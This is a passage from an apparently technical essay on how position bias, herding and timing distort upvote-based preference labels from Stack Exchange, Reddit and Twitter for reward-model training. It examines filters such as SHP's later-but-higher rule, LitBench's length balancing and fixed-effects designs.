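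One group of 270 workers saw the answers without scores. Another 228 workers saw a score beside each answer and were told it was the number of people who had previously chosen that answer. The scores were actually random numbers, sorted with the highest at the top. The page therefore looked like an ordinary Stack Exchange page, but an answer's position and score were unrelated to its quality.

Without displayed scores, workers who saw eight answers favoured the first few, but those who saw two favoured the last, a result the researchers could not explain. With scores, the first answer was the most popular choice whether workers saw two answers or eight. The top half of the list received 58% of choices when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. A position correction estimated on pages with eight answers could therefore be too strong for pages with two, and could even have the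 wrong sign if scores are not displayed.

Attention explains part of the preference for the top. The researchers tracked how long each worker's mouse pointer spent over each answer, and answers with more pointer time were more likely to win. But with eight answers, workers preferred the top more strongly than pointer times would predict, so they were not just overlooking the lower answers.

Once position was held fixed, the size of the score had no detectable effect. An answer in first position did about as well with a high random score as with a lower one. This result does not necessarily contradict Muchnik and colleagues, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Muchnik and colleagues compared comments that had an extra vote with similar comments that did not. Burghardt and colleagues held position fixed and compared higher scores with lower ones, and the first answer always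 had the highest score on the page. Workers may have noticed which answer had the highest score without caring about the size of its lead.

On this reading, scores did influence the workers, because showing sorted scores shifted their preference from the second of two answers to the first. Burghardt and colleagues conclude that the ordering of the scores strengthens position bias, whatever their values. They also mention early results in which scores had little effect even when shuffled independently of position. If these results hold up, scores may matter mainly when they match the order of the answers on the page.

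The tasks also differed. Mechanical Turk workers had to pick exactly one answer, so a high score could not increase turnout. On the news site, people could abstain, and higher turnout was part of the effect. The workers' choices also did not change the scores that later workers saw, so an early advantage could not build up. Finally, a question about English usage often has a correct answer, whereas readers of a political comment can agree or disagree with it.

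Outside evidence about quality may weaken herding more generally. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016), in *Culling the Herd*, studied "likes" for films on a video-on-demand service and tentatively concluded that ratings are more robust when people can learn about quality elsewhere. A programmer who runs the code in an answer before voting has similar protection.

Burghardt and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect of displaying scores, because only 228 workers saw them. Their null result is therefore weak evidence that displayed scores are harmless. The experiment gives stronger evidence that position matters even when it carries no information.

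The study compared the workers' choices with real votes on non-technical Stack Exchange forums, about 790,000 on pages with two visible answers and 43,000 on pages with eight. The workers' choices and the real votes varied with answer position in a similar way. This is reassuring about using paid workers, but it doesn't show that position causes the whole pattern on the real forums, where the top answers are presumably also better.

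### A worked example from Stack Overflow

In 2021 Stack Overflow tested two ways of ordering answers. Whoever asks a question on the site can accept one answer, which then carries a green checkmark. The site had always pinned this answer to the top, even when another had a higher score. During the test, half of users saw the accepted answer first, and the other half saw the answers sorted by score. Stack Overflow published the results in a September 2021 post and then permanently stopped pinning accepted answers.

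One outcome was how often users copied text from an answer. According to an earlier Stack Overflow blog post (2021), the site's tracking tool recorded each copy, including whether the copied text was code, the post's score and whether the asker had accepted it. The accepted answer had a copy rate of 6.9% when it was on top and 3.9% when it was lower down. The highest-scored answer had a copy rate of 11.2% when it was on top.

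These are three of the four rates in the earlier example of the joke and the explanation, and the product model supplies the other:

| | Top place | Lower down |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Highest-scored answer | 11.2% | 6.3% if the product model holds |

As in that example, the first row gives the effect of position (6.9/3.9 = 1.77), and the first column gives a measure of quality (11.2/6.9 = 1.62). The missing rate is then 11.2% divided by 1.77, or 6.3%.

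Suppose that a developer has only the records from the half of users who saw answers sorted by score. The highest-scored answer has a rate of 11.2% and the accepted answer 3.9%, a ratio of 2.87. A label favoring the highest-scored answer would be right, but its apparent advantage is far too large because the ratio combines a factor of 1.62 for quality with 1.77 for position. With only the other half's records, the developer would wrongly label the accepted answer as preferred, because it leads by 6.9% to about 6.3%.

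Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if each copy counts as a choice between the two answers, the highest-scored answer wins 62% of the choices when each has the top place. It wins 74% in the records sorted by score and about 48% in the records with the accepted answer pinned. Depending on how the page orders the answers, a reward model trained on these choices would learn a clear preference for the highest-scored answer, an exaggerated one, or a slight preference for the other answer.

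The estimate of 1.77 for position is the more reliable of the two because users were randomly assigned to an order, and the answer had the same text, score and checkmark in both. The comparison must use the same questions for both orders, and only those where the accepted answer is not also the highest-scored one, because an answer that is both appears in the same place in either order.

"Lower down" in the table also covers different positions. An accepted answer that loses its pin can fall to second place or to tenth, depending on its score, but the highest-scored answer falls only to second place when another answer is pinned above it. Its real rate there, the fourth rate, was therefore probably higher than 6.3%. If it was above 6.9%, even the pinned order would have given the right label, but we can't tell without the actual figure.

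The figure of 1.62 for quality compares two answers in the same place, but users could still see the scores and checkmarks. A higher score may have attracted copies to one answer and a checkmark to the other, and it is unclear which had the stronger effect. A test would have to hide both to remove their effects, just as the online game GuessTheKarma hid the scores of the Reddit posts its players compared. Copying is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people copy code to try it, and a good explanation may leave them with nothing to copy.

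The highest-scored answer received its votes while the site pinned a competitor above it. Unless it was much older, its lead in votes therefore probably understates how much voters preferred it.

The changes in upvotes during the test were not statistically significant, but this does not show that position has no effect on votes. Users must earn some reputation before they can vote, while anyone can copy, so voters are a smaller and more experienced group. The factor of 1.77 applies to copies, and using it to correct vote totals assumes that voters respond to position the same way as people looking for code.

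## Comparing comments within the same thread

Most developers cannot shuffle a site's answers or assign votes at random. They have only the platform's records, and they usually make those votes comparable by using within-thread pairs, which are two replies to the same post. Votes from different threads are hardly comparable because, as Gao and colleagues note, a dull comment in a very popular thread can collect more feedback than an interesting one in a quiet forum.

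### What a shared thread removes

Suppose that a comment's expected votes are the product of three numbers: the visitors to the thread, the share of visitors who see the comment (s), and the share of those readers who approve of it (a). For two comments in one thread the number of visitors is the same, so it cancels:

votes for A / votes for B = (s_A / s_B) × (a_A / a_B)

Comparing comments within a thread also controls for topic, since both comments answer the same post. This suits reward models, which learn only differences between replies to the same prompt.

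Comparing comments within the same thread only partly controls for differences in audience. If a thread spreads beyond its forum, regulars may read one comment and outsiders another, depending on which comment was near the top at the time, so the two approval rates would reflect different groups of people.

The formula still includes the ratio s_A / s_B, so the effects of posting time and order remain. The effects of earlier votes also remain and can change both ratios. Gao and colleagues found that among replies to the same comment, early ones got more votes and more replies. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar advantage on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Early entry also helped first-time participants,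 so the advantage does not come only from experienced debaters arriving first.

### The later-but-higher rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), released in 2023, excludes every pair in which the head start could explain the result. It has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Its creators chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value replies for their helpfulness. In each subreddit, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring posts and searched for similar ones, which gave them up to 7,500 posts. They then took at most 50 comments from each post.

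They then dropped posts that linked to another page or that the poster had edited, along with comments by moderators, deleted users and the poster. They kept only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2 (one net upvote). From the remaining comments, they formed a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. An earlier comment has been visible for longer, so it may score higher only because of that extra exposure. By this reasoning, a later comment with a higher score must have earned it on merit.

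The inference is short enough to write out. Let V be a comment's net votes, N the number of people who saw it and a = V / N its net approval rate, with L for the later comment and E for the earlier one. If V_L > V_E and N_L ≤ N_E, then

a_L = V_L / N_L ≥ V_L / N_E > V_E / N_E = a_E

This comparison assumes that the later comment had no more readers than the earlier one (N_L ≤ N_E), but a weaker condition is enough. The label is right as long as the later comment's advantage in readers is smaller than its advantage in votes (N_L / N_E < V_L / V_E). For example, a later comment with twice the votes could have had almost twice the readers. Inferring higher quality from a higher approval rate also requires that both comments had similar kinds of readers, and that those readers judged the text without regard to its score.

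The first step of the inference fails if V_L is negative. SHP's minimum score rules that out, but its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, allows Stack Exchange answers with negative scores. SHP-2 has between one and ten million pairs from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Suppose that a later answer has a score of −1 from 10 readers and an earlier one has −2 from 100. The later answer has a higher score and fewer readers, so the rule labels it as preferred, even though its net disapproval rate is 10%, compared with 2% for the earlier answer.

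SHP's card, the page that documents the dataset, gives two contradictory timing rules. In the introduction, the preferred comment is the later one, but the list of selection criteria requires it to come "no later than" the other. The data follow the introduction. One field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and according to the card this number is never negative. A developer who rebuilt the dataset from the list of criteria would collect the pairs that the creators meant to exclude.

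### Pairs with no usable information

The paper that the SHP card asks users to cite does not describe the dataset. When a user asked about this in the online discussion *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a maintainer explained that the team had built SHP after the paper, using its methods, and that those methods had led them to the rule.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much a given kind of model can learn about a label from a text. An encrypted sentence still contains all its original information about whether the writer was pleased, but a model that cannot decrypt it can use none of that information. To measure the usable part, researchers train one model on texts with their labels and another on the labels with the texts left blank, then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct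 labels in new data.

Usable information is measured in bits. If the two labels are equally common, the model without the texts can do no better than give the correct label a probability of 50%, a loss of 1 bit per pair. If the model with the texts always gives the correct label a probability of 80%, its loss is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, so the text provides 0.68 bits of usable information per pair.

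According to the maintainer, the team first labelled all pairs by score, regardless of when the comments were posted, and found that neither T5 nor a version of GPT-3 could extract any usable information. When they then examined individual pairs, they found that the higher-scoring comment had come later in all of the easiest ones to predict. After they restricted the data to pairs with this timing and applied some other filters, a large T5 model could extract about as much information as from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people compared replies from a chatbot.

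The figure of zero is surprising, and results from other collections do not support it. Gao and colleagues did not require the winner to be the later reply, yet their model picked the reply with more net votes in 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 53.1% for choosing by length alone and 57.1% for a score based on single words. Wang and colleagues trained a model on Reddit pairs, again with no timing rule. It matched the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, only 55.1% of the time, but that is above the 50% expected by chance, and it did far better on RewardBench.

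The measure may account for part of the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is, because a model becomes badly calibrated well before it starts to choose the wrong label. For example, a model that picks the right comment 60% of the time but always reports 80% confidence has an average log loss of 1.12 bits. Giving each comment a 50% chance yields 1 bit, so by this measure the model would appear to have learned nothing from the text. The SHP team also used older models and its own selection of forums. Its result is better read as a failure of these models to learn from these pairs than as evidence that raw votes contain no signal.

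The more serious problem is using learnability to choose a filter. Usable information measures how much a model can learn about the label from the text, regardless of what produced the label. In their own paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information that BERT, a widely used language model, could use in a popular dataset for detecting hate speech. A model could therefore predict the labels easily by spotting words. Similarly, models trained on SHP reach 72% to 73% accuracy on held-out pairs, which shows that the labels follow some pattern in the text, but not that the pattern is quality.

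### When the later comment has more readers

An older comment has been on the page longer but may have had fewer readers, because readers do not arrive evenly. Suppose comment A appears while a thread is quiet, and 6% of the people who see it upvote it. Comment B appears later and only 4% of its readers upvote it, but a few quick votes put it at the top just as the thread spreads to a much larger audience. Most of the new visitors read B and never scroll to A.

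| | Approval | Views | Votes | Votes if 8,000 people had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (earlier) | 6% | 2,100 | 126 | 480 |
| B (later) | 4% | 8,000 | 320 | 320 |

B was posted later and has the higher score, so the rule keeps the pair and labels B the better comment, even though A is 50% better. B outscores A once it has more than 3,150 views, which is 1.5 times A's total, and here it has 3.8 times as many views as A. That ratio is not extreme, since Hogg and Lerman estimated an even larger gap in attention between the top and middle of a list.

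The card suggests that developers may want to train only on pairs with a large ratio between the two scores, and shows results for a ratio of at least 2. Under the weaker condition above, a higher ratio does make the inference more robust, but this pair's ratio is about 2.5, so it would still be included. A cut-off of 4 would remove it, along with a great many sound pairs, and a large enough burst of traffic could still push a misleading pair past any cut-off.

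SHP has no view counts, so it is hard to say how often this happens on Reddit. Early comments get more votes on average, which supports the assumption for typical pairs, but the rule does not keep typical pairs.

### Selecting on the outcome

The filter keeps a pair only if the later comment won, on the assumption that the earlier comment had more readers. Suppose this assumption holds for 900 of 1,000 pairs, and in the other 100 the later comment had far more readers. If the later comment wins 20% of the 900 and 80% of the 100, the filter keeps 180 pairs from the first group and 80 from the second. The assumption is then false for 31% of the pairs it keeps, compared with 10% of the original pairs. Some of the 80 labels will still be right, but a burst of late traffic can help a later comment win, so the filter keeps a disproportionate share of the pairs where this happened.

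A second consequence would remain even if every label were correct. Suppose another 1,000 threads each have a short early reply and a long later one, and readers have no general preference for either length. Because of the head start, the short reply has the higher score in 700 threads and the long one in 300. A reward model trained on all the pairs would learn that short replies are better. The rule discards the 700, and a model trained on the remaining 300 would learn that long replies are always better. The long reply may well have been better in each of those 300 threads, but the sample is biased because it leaves out the threads where the short reply was as good or better, which could not be confirmed under the rule.

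SHP's filter keeps only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so the first comment in a thread can never win. The filter was meant to remove the influence of timing. It does remove the advantage of being early from individual labels, but it also makes lateness perfectly correlated with winning across the dataset. A model isn't given the timestamps, but it can learn textual cues that go with lateness, such as greater length or remarks about what others have already said, and every such cue will help it predict the label.

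This matters particularly for anyone who turns the pairs back into a ranking. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses SHP's released comparisons to derive a preference score for each reply to posts on r/explainlikeimfive. If such a score counts wins and losses, it will automatically favour late replies.

Herding is a separate difficulty. According to the SHP dataset card, the labels may not match what people would choose if they voted independently without seeing the score, and models trained on them may not generalise to such settings. When B arrives, A may already display a high score. If B overtakes A despite that disadvantage, the evidence for B is stronger than the votes alone suggest. Once B is ahead, though, its displayed score works in its favour, and a boost of the size that Muchnik and colleagues measured could leave it with a higher score than a slightly better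 comment.

Others who use the data tend to omit these qualifications. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trains reward models on SHP and classes it as "human-annotated", in contrast to synthetic datasets. People wrote the comments and voted on them, but nobody asked them to compare the two comments in a pair.

### Matching on time

A developer can compare replies posted at about the same time instead of requiring the later reply to win. Gao and colleagues did this for DialogRPT, a family of ranking models trained on Reddit data. They paired replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other. The winner had to lead by a minimum margin in both votes and percentile rank, and it could not have more downvotes than upvotes.

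Either reply can be the preferred one under this design, so being posted later does not reveal the label. The length baseline was only 53.1% accurate, which suggests that preference was also less correlated with length than it can be in later-but-higher pairs. But an hour is a long time in a fast thread. A reply posted two minutes after a comment and one posted fifty minutes later count as simultaneous, although the first may have been at the top for most of the time the thread was active. A narrower window would reduce this advantage but leave fewer pairs. No window removes the effects of order and early votes, because the first few votes can still place two comments posted in the same minute far apart on the page.

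Gao and colleagues recognised that visibility and social influence might still affect votes after their matching, so they used the paid judges mentioned earlier as a control. Their feedback models, combined with weights fitted to the judges' choices, agreed with the judges on 62.9% of pairs of machine-written replies. Agreement rose to 79.2% when they added a model that recognises human-like replies. The feedback models had learned something from the votes that independent judges also cared about, but much of the final accuracy came from the added model, which did not use votes.

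Matching on time also works without threads. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* compares the citations of papers from the same field and year. This has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a paper published in January has had eleven more months to collect citations than one published in December. Papers in the same field also have much less in common than comments answering the same question.

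A third option is to keep pairs with different posting times and give the model timing information as an input. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) assembled up to 100,000 pairs from each of 680 subreddits, labelled by net votes, and compared their own method with several others on 45 of the subreddits. One of these other methods, ValueScope, adds information about time to the text of each comment. In principle, a model trained this way can separate the effect of timing on votes from the effect of the text, and a developer can then use it to compare two comments with their times set equal. This keeps the pairs that SHP discards, but it requires similar comments posted at different times, and a model that can infer from the text that a comment was posted late may still confuse the two effects. The comparison in *PrefPalette* cannot show whether this approach gives better labels,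 because it tests how well each method predicts which comment got more votes, and timing affected those votes.

### Stack Exchange without a time filter

Many developers use no timing rule for Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues didn't use one, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* uses all pairs of answers with different scores from another widely used Stack Exchange collection, after excluding sites and posts that consist mostly of code.

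An earlier answer's head start may do less harm on Stack Exchange than on Reddit. In Wang and colleagues' data, most questions have a single answer and questions typically have fewer than six, so readers can often see every answer with little scrolling. People also keep finding old questions long after the first day, which should make a head start of a few hours matter less. Stack Exchange also did better than Reddit in Wang and colleagues' trial on the choices of Chatbot Arena users (62.8% against 55.1%), but this may be because its pairs contain better text, since the site moderates strictly and has few very short answers. A fair test would train one model on all Stack Exchange pairs and another on an equal number of time-matched pairs, then compare both with the judgments of people who had seen no votes.

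A pair can also contain a text that no reader of the thread saw. Kim and colleagues supplemented their pairs from mental-health forums by taking a post's top two comments as preferred and their own model's reply as rejected. The comments were popular with voters, but nobody on the forum could vote on the model's reply. The label therefore depends on the researchers' assumption that the human comments were better, and a model trained on these pairs can fit the labels by learning to tell human writing from its own.

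### Awards from the original poster

Tan and colleagues used deltas from r/changemyview instead of vote totals. A poster whose view has changed replies to the successful argument with a delta symbol (Δ) and explains what was convincing. Each delta comes from one identifiable person who has read the argument, whereas a score combines votes from an unknown crowd. Unlike a score, a delta does not grow with traffic or build on earlier votes.

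For each argument that won a delta, the researchers found the losing argument in the same thread that shared the most vocabulary with it. They left out opening replies of fewer than 50 words, which are often just questions. They also required at least ten challengers and at least three failed arguments before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had likely seen enough alternatives. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

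Entry order alone predicted the winner in only 54.3% of the training pairs, so the matching seems to have removed most of the threefold advantage of entering early. Length was a better predictor, with about 60% accuracy for opening replies. The researchers did not have enough data to match on length too, so they cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and repeated the analysis. Successful arguments still tended to use different content words from the original post, and measures of this overlap predicted success about as well as before.

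The labels on losing arguments are the weak point, because a reply can fail to earn a delta for reasons other than its quality. The poster gives a delta for a change of mind, and a poster already convinced by one reply has less left to change when an equally good reply arrives an hour later. Posters who gave any deltas gave only 1.5 on average. A reply may lack a delta because it came late, or because the poster never read it, since Reddit's display order depends on votes here too. A delta also records what persuaded one person with one set of beliefs, which is narrower than quality as defined for preference labels. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of the features they found cause persuasion.

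Still, deltas could help to check votes. SHP contains 41,646 vote-labelled pairs from r/changemyview, the fourth most of any forum in the dataset. Where the poster gave a delta to only one comment in a pair, a developer could check how often the later-but-higher rule picks that comment. Frequent disagreement would be a reason to doubt the rule, but agreement would not prove that it works, because an early delta may itself attract votes.

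### How LitBench filters its pairs

*LitBench* adds more safeguards to a version of SHP's rule. Fein and colleagues took their training stories from an existing collection of r/WritingPrompts posts from before 2023. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). They then paired stories written for the same prompt if the later story had the higher score and their upvotes differed by at least 25%.

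At this point the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so a model could have reached that accuracy by always picking the longer story. Readers may prefer longer stories, or longer stories may take more time to write and so be posted later, which would give them an advantage under the rule. The researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The test set went through the same filters, but all its stories date from 2023 or later.

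To check the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small models on larger, less filtered sets and tested them on *LitBench*. Without the timing rule, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule but without length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story. Models trained on the fully filtered pairs did better than both. The researchers take this as support for their method, but the test pairs follow the same timing rule as the training pairs, so the preferred story is always the later one in both sets. A model that had learned to recognise late stories would therefore score well, and dropping the rule from training would lower its score even if the rule did not improve the labels.

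The 65% is more interesting than the drop. Early stories presumably win more often when there is no timing rule, so whatever the model learned about early stories should have misled it on a test in which the late story always wins. Length could not help either, because the test set is balanced for length. The model still did clearly better than chance, so it must have learned something about what readers like that does not depend on being early. This is better evidence that votes contain a usable preference than a high score on pairs selected in the same way as the training data. SHP could easily be tested in a similar way, by training a model on pairs where the later comment won and testing it on pairs where the earlier one did, with a similar range of lengths.

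Like *EnGRICH*, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes *LitBench* pairs in its training data, 12,000 of them.

Spangher and colleagues, whose 2026 collection also covers r/WritingPrompts, correct for many more distortions after the fact. They search for features that predict votes without reflecting the quality of the work, such as the time of day of a post. Some tests check whether a feature carries information from outside the text. Others check whether it predicts votes only because it is correlated with something else. For example, first-person narration might predict upvotes only because horror prompts attract both. Finally, a language model judges whether the feature concerns the work or its circumstances. To test the method, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and their tests detected it.

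The researchers correct for features they consider spurious in one of three ways. If a feature is present in more than 60% of the data, they compare only texts that are alike in that respect. If it is a separable piece of text, such as a signature, they delete it. Otherwise, they estimate how much of the model's score the feature predicts and subtract that part. On r/WritingPrompts, the full model initially had a 79% chance of ranking a randomly chosen popular story above an unpopular one. This fell towards 73% as the researchers corrected for more features, up to 70, so about a fifth of the model's advantage over chance had come from features they considered spurious.

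Such a correction can also remove too much. If careful writers tend to post in the evening, subtracting the effect of posting time also subtracts some of the effect of careful writing. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for these variables changes what they are measuring. The correction can also remove too little, because it can only detect distortions that show up in the text or the records, and a story's votes may come from an hour at the top of the page that may not show up in either.

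## Following the same item or author across settings

Some researchers look for an item that appears more than once, or an author who writes about the same thing twice, instead of comparing different comments in one thread. Anything that stays the same both times cannot explain a difference in votes.

### What a constant absorbs

The usual tool is a regression with fixed effects, which here means a separate constant for each item:

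votes on item i in setting t = αᵢ + βₜ + noise

The constant αᵢ is specific to the item, and βₜ is the effect of the setting, such as an hour, a forum or a place on the page. Suppose a joke gets 40 votes when posted in the morning and 70 when reposted in the evening. Another joke, posted only in the evening, gets 60. The second joke has more votes per posting (60 against 55), but only because it was never posted in the morning. The first joke's two postings give an evening effect of 30 votes, so the second joke would have got about 30 in the morning, against 40 for the first.

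Subtracting one appearance from the other removes αᵢ, the item's constant, which includes everything about the joke that stays the same, such as its subject, its wording and how funny people find it. If the same famous author posts the joke both times, αᵢ also includes the effect of the author's fame, so an item's constant does not necessarily measure its quality.

The constant does not capture anything that changes between appearances. Suppose the second joke gets 80 votes. The regression ranks it ahead, with a morning equivalent of 50 against 40. But some evening readers had already seen the first joke that morning. If this reduced its evening total by 20 votes, the first joke would have got 90 in the evening as a new joke, and it is the better one. The regression underestimates the evening effect because it doesn't account for the first joke being a repeat. A change of audience between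 appearances can cause the same kind of error.

Comparing the same item across positions or audiences measures the effect of visibility, and the item constants then serve as estimates of quality. To measure the effect of wording, we can compare differently worded messages by the same author on the same topic. Each pair of such messages is already a preference label, but these labels cover only authors who say the same thing twice.

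### Articles moving through a ranking

An article on a news site passes through many positions in a day, so it can act as its own control. Stoddard recorded votes and positions on Hacker News and several subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. The model described earlier, with a constant for each article and each position, is a fixed-effects regression in which the effects multiply. Stoddard's full version adds two things that change over an article's life, its age and its displayed score:

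expected votes = exp(article + position + b₁ × age + b₂ × log(score))

To check the method, Stoddard fitted a similar model to the Music Lab worlds that sorted songs by downloads, and used it to predict downloads in the group that saw songs in random order with no counts. The predictions were too low overall but otherwise matched closely. Scaling every prediction by roughly the same factor does no harm to preference labels, because it doesn't change which songs rank higher. However, Music Lab was an easier case than Reddit because each song had eight separate histories, so a song that was unlucky in one world could be near the top in another. A Reddit article has only one history, and it usually moves down the page as it ages.

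For r/news and r/pics, the full model implausibly estimated that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, apparently because the score term had absorbed the effect of position. Stoddard dropped the score term for those two subreddits, although the model predicted votes slightly better with it.

The rank correlation between articles' estimated quality and their final scores ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. Mediocre articles seldom became hits, and very good ones seldom ended with low scores. Stoddard concluded that popularity is a better guide to quality than the Music Lab results had suggested. But if quality and popularity follow a joint normal distribution, the higher-scored article is the better one in only about 69% of random pairs on r/worldnews and 80% on Hacker News, so pairwise labels based on scores would often be wrong.

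Even these figures are probably too high, because the quality estimates come from the same votes as the scores. An article that by chance gets more votes than its quality and position would predict has both a higher score and a higher estimated quality, which raises the correlation. For Reddit, Stoddard also multiplied each article's voting rate by its share of upvotes minus its share of downvotes, without correcting those shares for herding. Muchnik and colleagues found in an experiment that a displayed vote can change the balance of upvotes and downvotes. Players of GuessTheKarma, who judged posts without seeing their scores, agreed with Reddit's scores much less than Stoddard's result would suggest.

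The study also leaves out most submissions. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in the period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and the rest had too few observations to estimate a constant. Votes mislead most about good articles that nobody noticed, and this method cannot identify them.

Stoddard took more care over changing audiences. An article at the top of r/news may also appear on Reddit's front page, where people who never visit r/news vote on it. Stoddard therefore discarded observations from the top few positions of each subreddit and from nights and weekends. Repeat exposure is harder to exclude. The age term allows for readers who have already seen an article, but it gives every article in a forum the same rate of decline. The model will therefore underestimate the initial quality of a breaking story that goes stale in two hours and overestimate that of a picture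 that stays funny all day.

### The same answer before and after acceptance

On Stack Exchange, a sharper change occurs when the asker accepts an answer and its checkmark appears. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017), in *The myopia of crowds*, used this change to study voting in 250 of the site's communities. Their model used a dozen features to predict which answers get votes, including an answer's place on the page, its score, its share of all the words on the page, and whether the asker eventually accepted it. They fitted the model separately to votes cast before and after the acceptance.

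This feature predicted votes even before acceptance, presumably because voters and askers tend to like the same answers. After acceptance it usually predicted votes more strongly, and the difference grew with the number of answers. Burghardt and colleagues conclude that voters use the checkmark as a shortcut, especially when there is a lot to read.

The paper argues that acceptance changes nothing about an answer except the signal. But acceptance could also change the answer's place on the page, since Stack Overflow pinned accepted answers to the top throughout the study period (2009 to 2014). The regression includes page order, but the paper describes the default order as sorted by score and does not mention the pin. If the page-order variable ignored the pin, part of the checkmark's apparent effect is an effect of position. That part could be large, because pinning raised the copy rate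 of accepted answers by 77% in Stack Overflow's own test.

The voters change as well, and Burghardt and colleagues raise the possibility of "lazy" late voters who rely more on shortcuts than early ones. The regression has no constants for individual answers or voters, so it compares two groups of votes rather than following each answer. An answer accepted within minutes contributes almost nothing to the "before" group, however many votes it collects later. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *The Myopia of Crowds*, a preprint of the same study, that they cannot completely separate shortcuts from answer quality. A voter who trusts the checkmark may also be acting sensibly, because the asker has often tried the answer and found that it works.

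Whichever explanation is right, if acceptance attracts later votes, it counts for more in the labels than the one extra upvote Wang and colleagues gave it. A developer could use only the votes cast before acceptance, but this would discard many votes and keep mostly those of early voters.

### The same pictures under new titles

Reddit users frequently repost pictures, usually with a new title and often in another subreddit. To find out what a title contributes, Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, used a reverse image search to collect 132,307 submissions of 16,736 images. Without repeated images, a model would learn that "kittens" is a good word for a title, even though people were voting for the picture.

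They first divided each submission's score by the average for its subreddit at that hour. They then predicted this adjusted score from a constant for the image plus a freshness term, which accounts for repeat exposure that the constant alone would miss. The freshness term shrinks with every earlier submission, and shrinks more if that submission was recent or successful. How much it shrinks also depends on where the image appeared before. An image that has done well in a large subreddit rarely does well again in a small one, because readers there have already seen it, but an image from a small subreddit can still find a new audience in a large one.

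Lakkaraju and colleagues attributed to the title whatever the model failed to predict. On randomly held-out submissions, the model without titles explained 53% of the variation in scores, and adding the language of the title raised this to 62%. Title language alone explained only 8%. So the picture and its circumstances mattered far more than the title, whose effect was hard to see until the model accounted for them.

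The leftover variation also includes luck. One picture, of a bear carrying Abraham Lincoln, appeared 25 times. Four of its titles were "'Merica!" or a close variant, and only the second of the four succeeded. Such luck averages out over many titles, but a label based on two submissions of one picture could easily be wrong.

The researchers then tested their model on Reddit itself. They took 85 images, gave each a title that the model rated highly and one that it rated poorly, and posted both versions at about the same time, which avoids most of the staleness problem. The submissions with highly rated titles earned a total score of 10,959, against 3,438 for the others. But the two versions went to different communities, whose sizes and tastes may account for some of the gap. Two of the posts with highly rated titles also reached Reddit's front page, and a few very popular posts can dominate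 a total, so the threefold difference is a poor measure of how often the better title won.

Reposted items are also unusual. Stoddard found that of 61,110 YouTube videos submitted to r/videos in 2012, fewer than one in five appeared there more than once. Videos with over a million YouTube views had 3.6 submissions on average, compared with 1.5 for all videos. Estimates from reposts therefore describe popular material best. Lakkaraju and colleagues' model needed around seven submissions per image to reach its full accuracy, and few texts of any kind appear that often.

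*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) takes a related approach to YouTube videos that people share on Reddit under rewritten titles, controlling for factors such as the video's popularity. Controlling for popularity removes less of the variation between videos than fitting a constant for each video would, because videos with equal view counts can still appeal very differently to Reddit users.

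### Two tweets about one link

Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, held the author fixed as well. They found 1.77 million pairs of tweets in which the same Twitter (now X) user posted the same link in different words, and checked which version got more retweets. At the time, Twitter showed tweets in strict chronological order, so no ranking algorithm favoured either version.

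Timing could still favour one of the two tweets. Followers who had seen the first might ignore the second, or the author might post the second at a busier hour. To measure this, Tan and colleagues used another 632,000 pairs in which the two tweets were identical except for spacing. These identical tweets often got different numbers of retweets, and the first had an advantage. But when the author had more than 5,000 followers and posted the tweets within 12 hours of each other, the second got about as many retweets as the first on average. The correlation between the two counts was 0.85 for these pairs and 0.31 for the rest. The researchers therefore kept only pairs that met both conditions.

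This design has the best check in this section on repeat exposure and changing audiences, because identical pairs reveal any bias without a theory of its source. A forum could run the same check wherever users post the same text twice. The identical pairs could also show how often luck alone produces a large gap, and so roughly how many labels are wrong.

Tan and colleagues discarded the half of the remaining pairs with the most similar wording, then kept the 5% in which the second tweet won by the most and the 5% in which it lost by the most. After they also limited the number of pairs per author, 11,404 were left, a small fraction of the original pairs. Because they took equal numbers from both ends, being second does not predict winning, unlike in SHP, where the later comment always wins. The cut-offs were a lead of at least 10 retweets for the second tweet and at least 15 for the first,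 so the first tweet may have kept a slight advantage.

106 Mechanical Turk workers saw samples from 100 pairs of tweets and guessed which tweet in each pair other people would be more likely to retweet. They were right 61.3% of the time on average. Each pair received 39 judgments, and the majority choice was right for 73% of all pairs and for more than 90% of those on which at least four-fifths of the workers agreed. So the retweet labels reflect something in the wording that strangers can recognise, although the workers were predicting other people's behaviour rather than stating their own preference.

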